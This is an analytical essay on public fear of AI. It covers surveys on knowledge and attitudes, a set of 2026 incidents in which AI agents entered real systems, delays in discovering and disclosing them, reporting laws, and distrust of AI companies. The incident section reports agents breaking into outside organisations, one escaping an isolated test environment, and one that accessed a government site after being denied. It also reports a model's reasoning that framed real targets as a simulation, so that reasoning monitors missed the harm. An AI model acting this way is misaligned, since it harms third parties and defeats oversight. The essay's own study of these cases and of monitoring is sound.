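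A similar story had spread in 2017. Researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The training rewarded good deals but did not reward sticking to English, and the bots drifted into a shorthand in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else". Kahn writes that the researchers changed the settings because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, and that the project continued. But newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down robots that invented their own language, and many implied that it had done so out of fear.

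Dhruv Batra, who worked on that experiment, thinks the models on Moltbook had probably trained on the news coverage of it, which would make their talk of secret languages "an echo of an echo of an echo". But the bots in the 2017 experiment did develop a shorthand because it helped them bargain, and later experiments have repeatedly produced similar private codes. The newspapers were wrong about why Facebook changed the experiment, but it is reasonable to worry that AI agents could start communicating in ways that people can't follow.

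### Whether people who know more are less afraid

Moltbook is a single episode, but the popular explanation is about people in general. Researchers have tested a similar idea about science. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum et al., 2008) combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts had slightly more favourable attitudes to science. The correlation was about 0.08 after adjusting for differences such as age and education, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. The relationship also varied by technology, so it may be different for AI.

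A small average effect can hide opposite effects in different groups. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, tested about 1,500 American adults on science and skill with numbers. Overall, higher scorers were very slightly less worried about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 for science and −0.09 for numbers. As scores rose, worry fell among people who valued hierarchy and individualism but rose slightly among people who valued equality and community. The two groups therefore differed most among the highest scorers. Kahan and colleagues argued that people use what they know to defend their group's position.

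Something like this could happen with AI if it becomes a partisan issue. It had hardly begun in October 2025, when Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. Education made no difference either, with 48% giving that answer both among people who had not gone beyond high school and among those with a four-year degree. The graduates were, however, more likely to think AI very or extremely beneficial, by 28% to 21%.

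Education is only a rough guide to what someone knows about AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested AI literacy directly with multiple-choice questions. They first asked 301 online participants to predict the result, and 64% expected people who know more about AI to want to use it more. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

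In studies that tested people's knowledge of AI, lower scorers were mostly more receptive to it. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population, they leaned more toward having AI rather than a human do tasks such as recommending what to do on a date. Each extra correct answer out of 25 was associated with a drop of 0.10 points on a seven-point scale of preference for AI, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.32. In another sample of 401 people, lower scorers also reported using AI more often. A comparison of 27 countries found a similar pattern, although it relied on measures such as AI-related job titles instead of a test.

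Tully and colleagues think this happens because AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Participants with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this helped explain their enthusiasm. But for tasks that don't seem to need distinctly human qualities, people with higher scores were keener on AI.

In a study of 1,000 people in the same paper, those who scored lower on a 17-question knowledge test were more afraid that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, take away their humanity or stop them connecting with each other. This is evidence against the idea that ignorance makes people unafraid of AI. Each extra correct answer went with 0.09 points less fear on a seven-point scale, so someone with 15 correct answers would on average be about half a point less afraid than someone with ten. The correlation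 works out at about −0.11, so test scores accounted for little more than 1% of the differences in fear.

People who knew less were thus slightly more afraid of AI and also more willing to use it. Someone can be amazed by a chatbot, use it every day and still dread what it will do to the world. Researchers who treated willingness to use AI as the opposite of fear would have wrongly concluded that people who knew less were less afraid.

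Even the 1% may not be an effect of knowing about AI. In the sample of 401 people, AI literacy correlated with general knowledge of subjects such as history and biology (0.51) and with readiness to adopt new technology (0.27). The result for fear is not adjusted for either. People with more general knowledge may be less fearful for other reasons, such as having safer jobs.

*AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports that nursing students with higher AI literacy were less anxious about AI, but warns that a survey taken at one time can't show that teaching them more would reduce their anxiety. *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, a study of trainee teachers, gives a similar warning. Fear could also affect knowledge. *Dynamic pathways in the development of university students’ AI literacy* hypothesizes that anxious students pay more attention to AI's risks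 and limits, and so learn more about it. If that happens often, it would hide some of the calming effect of knowledge, because the well-informed group would include people who learned about AI because they were afraid of it.

In the YouGov data from late 2024, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more concerned than others that it might end the human race. In Tully and colleagues' study, people who scored well when tested on their knowledge of AI were less afraid. The two results don't contradict each other, because the questions and samples differ. People who read a lot of alarming news about AI may also feel well informed without being able to explain how a chatbot produces a sentence.

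### Use is not knowledge either

Frequent use is another poor substitute for knowledge, as the Searchlight poll showed. Frequent users are less pessimistic about AI, but only on some subjects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 and divided them by how often they had used AI in the past month. The table gives the share of each group that expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

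| Expected negative effect on | No use | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were far more hopeful than non-users about education, where they may have seen AI help them learn. The two groups' views on jobs and privacy were practically the same. Those harms depend on what employers and companies do with AI, which users don't learn about by asking a chatbot for help with a letter.

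The table can't show that using AI makes people more hopeful about the country, because people who expect AI to do harm may avoid it. Pew found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years. The newer survey covered 5,119 adults, and Good Morning America dates it to February 2026. If using chatbots calmed people much, concern about AI should have fallen as use grew, but it stayed level over those years in Pew's long-running series. Worrying news about AI could have cancelled out a calming effect, so the steady level of concern is only weak evidence against one.

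### Experiments that teach people about AI

An experiment can separate cause from correlation by teaching some people, chosen at random, how AI works and comparing their fear with everyone else's. Chen, Kim and colleagues came close to this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). They analysed answers from 470 American adults, recruited in November 2024, who had no specialist knowledge of AI or computer science. One group watched a video of under five minutes that explained how a language model generates text. A second group watched a video that presented the models as tools, a third watched one that presented them as possible companions, and a fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated how far such models have each of 40 mental abilities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

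The companion video made people attribute more of a mind to the models, but the video about the mechanism did not make them attribute less. In a second study, with 604 people, the mechanism video made participants less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. A short lesson could therefore make people more careful users without weakening their picture of AI as a person, which is the picture most likely to frighten them. The lesson affected trust and overall feelings towards the models, but the researchers did not measure fear separately.

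Other experiments have taught people about the risks of AI instead of how it works, and people became warier. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who learned about the risks of using language models for health information had less trust in the models and their competence, and were less willing to follow their advice or share personal details with them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes studies in which some participants, chosen at random, saw a short warning before talking to a model that tried to change their minds. Lower trust is a sensible response to learning that a chatbot can mislead people, and people can have it without fearing AI.

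*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did measure something close to fear. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The median estimate of that risk, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. People least familiar with the subject beforehand tended to raise their estimates most, with a correlation of −0.38 between familiarity and the size of the change.

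These people had chosen to attend a talk about AI catastrophe, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more, so they were not typical of the public. The study had no comparison group and does not show how long the change lasted. The audience also learned arguments about danger, which is different from learning how a chatbot produces text. Still, if ignorance were the main source of fear, the least informed people should not have raised their estimates of the risk the most after an evening of learning about AI.

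## What happens when an AI agent's actions are discovered late

A person can understand how a language model produces text without knowing what a particular AI agent has done. In 2026, the companies that ran the agents often didn't know either. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems. The earliest happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

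The public learns of an AI agent's action after two delays. The discovery delay is the time between the action and the operator noticing it. The disclosure delay is the time between the operator noticing it and telling the public. A long discovery delay suggests that the operator wasn't watching or didn't recognise what it saw, while a long disclosure delay means that the operator knew and didn't tell the public. Headlines often treat these two different failings as one.

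### The incidents of 2026

Most of the incidents began as tests of how well a model can hack. Companies run such tests before releasing a model to help decide which safeguards it needs. In the usual test, called capture the flag, testers invent a company, hide secret information on its computers and instruct the model to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude was told it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real systems as if they belonged to the exercise.

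An outside firm, Irregular, had built those tests. It also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular blamed human error, saying that the invented company's name matched a real internet address and that some test environments had internet access by accident. CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's case to a similar mistake by a testing partner.

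In July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In the Australian case, nobody had asked OpenAI's agent to break into anything. It was researching public spending on medicines, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). When a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, denied it some information, the agent got in without permission.

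The table lists the cases by the date of the action, with the undated one last. "Not established" marks a missing date or detail.

| Whose model, and what it entered | Action | Discovery | Disclosure | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (early Claude Opus 4.6): outside organisations | January | August | September 9 | Anthropic | Unauthorised access |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7): a company | April or later | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic | User data copied, records deleted |
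| Anthropic (Claude Mythos 5): a public software library and a security company | April or later | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic | Harmful software ran on 15 outside systems; access to the security company's database |
| Anthropic (internal research model): a company | April or later | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic | Unauthorised access to the company's application |
| Google (Gemini): three companies | May | Not established | September 18, after a press report | Not established | None, according to Google |
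| OpenAI: Medicare statistics website | June 18 | Mid-August | September 23, by Australia's prime minister | OpenAI | Access to health spending statistics; no personal data, according to the government |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | Not established | July 16, by Hugging Face | Not established | Access to live systems |
| Meta: a company | Not established | Not established | August 5 | Not established | Not established |

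Anthropic has given only the months in which its models' actions took place. Sources disagree about the date of the Medicare access. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives July 18. TechSpot gives June 18, as does Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and TechCrunch. June is almost certainly right, because OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also places the access in that month.

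Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on August 4. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online, but in this case the testers had deliberately given it internet access. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also breached two Australian state bodies, and tried but failed to breach the US Department of Education's website.

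Opus 4.7 caused the worst damage that any of the companies has described. In July Anthropic wrote that the model had taken login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The Australian government called the information that OpenAI's agent had reached "not particularly sensitive". Nobody has reported a death or injury from any of these incidents. Like the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, they are alarming mainly because of what they suggest about later ones.

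### Why nobody noticed at the time

Each run of a test leaves a transcript, a record of the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. The evidence of the January incident was in Anthropic's files for about seven months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A person who checked one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to check them all. A minute would also be far too short for transcripts like those of the four incidents, whose runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run, reaching the real internet at about the 30th and publishing its harmful software at around the 1,400th.

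Companies therefore use AI to do most of the reading, but AI can miss things too. Anthropic's July search of 141,006 runs relied on an AI agent, which overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In the larger search that followed, a scan for traces of internet use, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

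Even someone who opened the right transcript might have seen nothing odd. Testers in a hacking exercise want the model to attack an invented company, and an attack on a real one looks much the same, especially if the two share a name. The Medicare website is public and popular with researchers, so an agent looking up medicine spending there looked much like an ordinary visitor.

The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-in either. Australia's security agencies also missed the Medicare access, and the government said an inquiry would examine why.

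Nobody was watching the tests because Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed they were isolated. If a test has no internet connection, the worst a model can do is break into a pretend company, so watching every step seems a waste of effort. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection until the July review. It also admitted that monitoring the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

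A model's reasoning can mislead a supervisor who reads it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real for only about 1% of the actions and described the results as part of a simulation for 72%.

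Anthropic then tested new monitoring software that reviews a model's reasoning after the event. The software caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated references to a simulation led it to treat the harm as unreal. Another new kind of monitor, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the activity in Australia. If these systems work as well in practice, they could cut some discovery delays from months to minutes. But both companies judged them on incidents they already knew about, and future incidents may be different.

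### How many incidents nobody knows about yet

Suppose that incidents happen at a steady rate and that the average discovery delay stays the same. The number of incidents that have happened but that no operator has noticed is then

undiscovered incidents = incidents per month × average discovery delay in months.

If there are two incidents a month and each is discovered after three months, the six incidents from the past three months are unknown at any given time. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate. If delays vary, multiplying the monthly rate by the average delay still gives the average number of unknown incidents, because one incident found after one month and another found after five add as much to the total, on average, as two found after three. If operators cut the average delay to a week, the average number unknown would fall from six to about half an incident.

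On July 22, the day before Anthropic began its review, at least five break-ins that are now known had already happened without their operators noticing. Four were Anthropic's and one was at Medicare. Google's three may also count, depending on when Google learned of them.

This gives people a fairly good reason to be uneasy even when there is no bad news. In the example, the company could truthfully announce in any month that it knew of no incidents in the past three months, but the announcement would be worthless because the company could not have known of any. The CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, was visible to everyone within hours. Late discovery also makes AI agents more of an unknown risk, and people tend to treat small accidents involving such risks as warnings.

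The formula leaves out incidents that nobody ever finds. Suppose 2.5 incidents happen each month and operators eventually discover four out of five. They eventually discover two of each month's incidents, so six of these are still unknown at any time, as before. The other 0.5 a month are never discovered and accumulate, reaching six after a year and 12 after two years.

Averages based on known cases also tend to understate the delay. A June 2026 incident that takes a year to discover is still unknown in December 2026, so any average calculated now leaves it out. For example, the three incidents Anthropic found in July dated from April or later, so they took less than four months to discover, while the one it missed took at least six.

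The formula's assumptions are also unrealistic. Companies found several incidents at once when they reviewed old records, so the number of undiscovered incidents probably rises for months and then drops suddenly. More companies are using agents, which could raise the rate of incidents even if each agent becomes safer. The calculation also ignores severity, although six unnoticed visits to public statistics would matter far less than one unnoticed attack on a hospital.

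### What people objected to

A review that uncovers old incidents can make them look like a sudden outbreak. The dated actions in the table are spread from January to July, but all the disclosures came in about ten weeks, from mid-July to late September. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) described Meta's case as the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed an outside company, although mostly the disclosures were recent, not the incidents. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) covered the January break-in, which was disclosed after other incidents but is the earliest in the table.

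Agents had been attacking companies for half a year by the time the attacks were announced in July. Someone who mistakes the announcement dates for event dates will conclude that the attacks began suddenly that month, though the correct timeline isn't especially comforting either.

Much of the coverage concerned the break-ins themselves. *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, said the case was fanning concerns about how developers can contain their models. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) placed it among recent disclosures about AI models "going rogue".

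In the Australian case, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected separately to the incident and to the delay in reporting it. He told reporters that he had expressed "extreme concern about this incident" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had also complained that the company took "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. OpenAI had sent its notice to a general email address.

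The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI didn't notice it for about 58 days, then knew about it for about 26 days before emailing the Australian government. The public found out 13 days after that email. TechSpot's headline stated that OpenAI "took three months to disclose" the breach, a period that includes the time before OpenAI noticed it. Bot Mutiny reports that government staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on September 11. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

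The headline therefore made the problem look like secrecy, although for well over half of the delay OpenAI did not know what had happened. This was unfair to OpenAI because it exaggerated how long the company withheld the news, but it was also too kind, because a company that withholds bad news at least knows what its agents have done. People who fear that AI is escaping human control have more reason to be disturbed by the 58 days before OpenAI found out than by the 26 days it then took to disclose what it knew.

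Google's delay cannot be divided this way because the discovery date is missing. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) states in its headline that Google "kept it quiet for months". The break-ins happened in May and Google confirmed them on September 18, so the total delay was about four months. Whether Google kept quiet for all of that time depends on when it discovered the break-ins. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, took a milder view and judged that the details pointed to human error.

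Politicians and headline writers aren't a sample of the public, however. The September polls from Quinnipiac and CBS News came after the first disclosures, but general questions about concern can't show whether people minded the break-ins, the delay or neither. Researchers could test this with a survey experiment. They could give everyone the same account of a break-in, but randomly vary whether the company found it after a day or after three months, and whether it then told the public at once or waited. Comparing the groups' answers would show how much each kind of delay adds to fear.

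### Why a late disclosure can be a good sign

A late disclosure is also evidence that someone looked and reported what they found. Anthropic was under no pressure from the organisations its models had attacked, since the ones it reached hadn't noticed. If it hadn't reviewed its old transcripts, the three incidents might never have been discovered. A company that never checks has nothing to disclose, and its clean record can look like safety. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the few AI companies without a disclosed security lapse, although its model's break-ins were by then four months old.

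If people trust a company less each time it discloses an incident, they reward companies that don't look for incidents. Better monitoring will probably produce more disclosures for a while, even if agents break into fewer systems, and anyone who counts only disclosures will think the danger is growing.

How much credit a company deserves depends on what it did after discovering the incident. Anthropic found its first three incidents on July 24, began notifying the affected organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. OpenAI also found the Australian access through its own review and reported it, but left the public announcement to the prime minister. Google confirmed its case only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, though it said it had made sure the three companies knew.

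Anthropic and OpenAI also didn't start looking entirely on their own initiative. Both began their reviews after the Hugging Face incident, which Hugging Face announced five days before OpenAI confirmed it. Anthropic had held the evidence of the January break-in for about half a year by then. The counterargument therefore shows that companies can find these incidents when they search, but not that they routinely search.

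Taking time over a disclosure can also help, because quick explanations are often wrong. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. Six weeks later, in September, it instead thought the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed, and said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis.

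OpenAI waited to share its findings because it wanted to give Australia a complete account. It later apologised for waiting and wrote that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner". Its investigation was still incomplete when it did share its findings. *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) reports a further disclosure on October 2. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company conceded on October 6 that it had botched its handling of the incident, as its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers.

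Anthropic's mistake was the less serious of the two, because a company can later correct an early explanation if it was labelled as preliminary. OpenAI knew about a weakness in a government website for almost four weeks while the government, as far as anyone has said, did not. Anyone else who found the weakness in that time could have used it. To be both quick and accurate, a company can warn the affected organisation on the first day and publish the full analysis when it is ready, though people may not believe that analysis.

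### Reporting deadlines

Governments have begun to set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, though the rules would have applied to few of these cases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

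The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries caused by loss of control over a model, or by someone tampering with or stealing the numbers that make up the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The only part that requires no actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

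None of the incidents in the table clearly meets that definition. Nobody died, the known damage was far below $1 billion, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done. The Hugging Face case comes closest because OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation, but a lawyer could argue that exploiting a software flaw isn't the same as deceiving the developer.

From January 1, 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will set a shorter deadline, requiring large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. The act did not apply in 2026, and even if it had, it would probably not have covered most of these incidents, because its definition of a safety incident is similar to California's.

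The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. A company that follows the code must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, so only the Act's general wording applies to it.

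The five-day limit is the most relevant one. Some of the break-ins could well be serious cybersecurity breaches, especially the one in which Opus 4.7 copied and deleted a company's data. Anthropic found that incident on July 24, so a first report would have been due by July 29, the day before it told the public. OpenAI found the Australian access in mid-August, so if the limit applied, it would have run out around August 20, three weeks before the email to Services Australia. The limit probably did not apply, because the agent reached statistics that the government called not particularly sensitive. The rules are also unclear about tests of unreleased models and victims outside the EU.

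Reporting deadlines limit how long a company can keep an incident from the authorities, but a company could meet every deadline and still leave the public uninformed. European companies report to regulators, and Californian companies report to a state office. California law exempts these reports from public records requests. The state office must publish a summary each year, starting in 2027, but without identifying details.

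The deadlines do even less about late discovery, because they start only once a company knows or has reason to believe that something has happened. No deadline anywhere would have started for Anthropic's January break-in until August. Requiring companies to search their agents' records every month, or to monitor agents with internet access while they run, would address that delay directly.

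## Why people doubt what AI companies say about risk

Hardly anyone outside an AI company can check its explanation of what its agent did or its estimate of how dangerous its next model will be. Everyone else has to decide how much to believe, and most Americans start with little trust in AI companies.

### How little trust there is

The largest survey on the subject comes from an AI company. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for its *Anthropic Public Record*. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest share for any institution listed. Trust was 19% for state and local governments, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

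Most heavy users of AI, who know the products well, still want someone to supervise the companies. About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all respondents. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

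Gallup reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% a year earlier but above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup's question covers all businesses that use AI, including banks and shops, so its 27% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 15%.

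Individual executives also poll badly. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a poll that asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted of the nine executives, at 35%. Sixty-nine percent distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI, and 81% distrusted Alex Karp of the data company Palantir. The poll asked about trust, and the word "hate" comes from the headline. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people in Britain have a negative opinion of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

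None of these questions measures whether people believe what a company tells them about danger. Anthropic asked who should make decisions, and YouGov's November 13 question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), was about the general trustworthiness of the leaders of major AI companies. Someone could think an executive is greedy and still believe his warning. How distrust affects fear depends on whether people suspect the companies of understating or exaggerating the danger, and the companies' critics disagree about which they are doing.

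### The charge that reassurance protects sales

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combined this announcement with much reassurance. Amodei wrote that nobody could reduce the risks of AI to zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small." He called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

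Some critics thought Dario Amodei was playing down the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that Amodei "has to take this position", because he could justify Anthropic's strategy only if he believed that careful companies can make AI safe. Anthropic builds some of the most powerful models in the world in the hope that competitors will copy its safety practices. If careful work can't make the risks acceptable, the company is speeding up development that it should be trying to stop.

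Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

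These critics don't all accuse Amodei of lying. An executive whose company depends on the risks being manageable may find the evidence that they are manageable more convincing than an outsider would. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares in an initial public offering (IPO). In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

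### The charge that warnings are advertising or lobbying

Other critics think the companies exaggerate. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, an American historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on a company's hype and adds to it. He applied it to academics and journalists who accepted a firm's claim that its product would transform society, but predicted that the results would be terrible instead of wonderful. On this view, a columnist who warns that a chatbot will soon outwit humanity is giving its maker free advertising.

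A company's warnings about AI risk can also advertise its own products. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, replied that Anthropic already had a marketing department and that it was called "existential risk". A customer might infer that a system capable of taking over the internet can also handle routine work such as invoices. Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are both slightly more afraid of it and keener to use it, so it is at least possible for a warning to frighten customers and attract them.

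The more common accusation is about regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing rules that would hurt smaller competitors. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. According to 404 Media, Clark had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

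Such rules can favour large firms because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose the law requires a safety test that costs $20 million for each model. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the test, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million could not afford it. The large company might therefore gain from the rule even though it dislikes paying.

In July 2026 Sacks made a related complaint about open models, which anyone can download and adapt. He argued that labelling Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft would stop American developers from building on them (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). In September, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks wanted the two companies to slow down and ask for nothing in return. He opposed a system of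 official approval and preferred to discipline AI companies through lawsuits over harmful products. By then he objected less to caution than to what he thought the companies wanted in exchange for it.

People who favour strict rules can share this suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The accusers can also have their own interests, since venture capitalists invest in the kind of start-up that Sacks said the rules were damaging.

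### What the companies reply

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

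Anthropic's positions on particular laws are better evidence than these denials. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter requirements on small companies that don't build the most powerful models. In his November essay, he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for harm and wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would more naturally ask for a federal law that shielded companies that followed it from lawsuits and stricter state rules. These positions weaken the charge but don't fully answer it, because the lighter requirements wouldn't apply to a newcomer that caught up with Anthropic or a developer that gave away an equally powerful model.

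Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes the fullest case that the warnings are sincere. He points out that many AI researchers with no company to promote are just as worried, and that Amodei took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Some employees have also risked or given up large sums of money because of their views. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes how 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing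 AI development. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, but it seems unlikely that so many employees are all taking part in a marketing campaign.

Alexander shows fairly convincingly that the fear is sincere. But he goes too far in calling all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". Someone can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer the remedy that suits their company. A sincere warning can also attract investors, whatever its author intended.

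He also discusses the suspicion that companies talk about extinction to distract people from present harms. Such talk probably doesn't distract people. In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential threats from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

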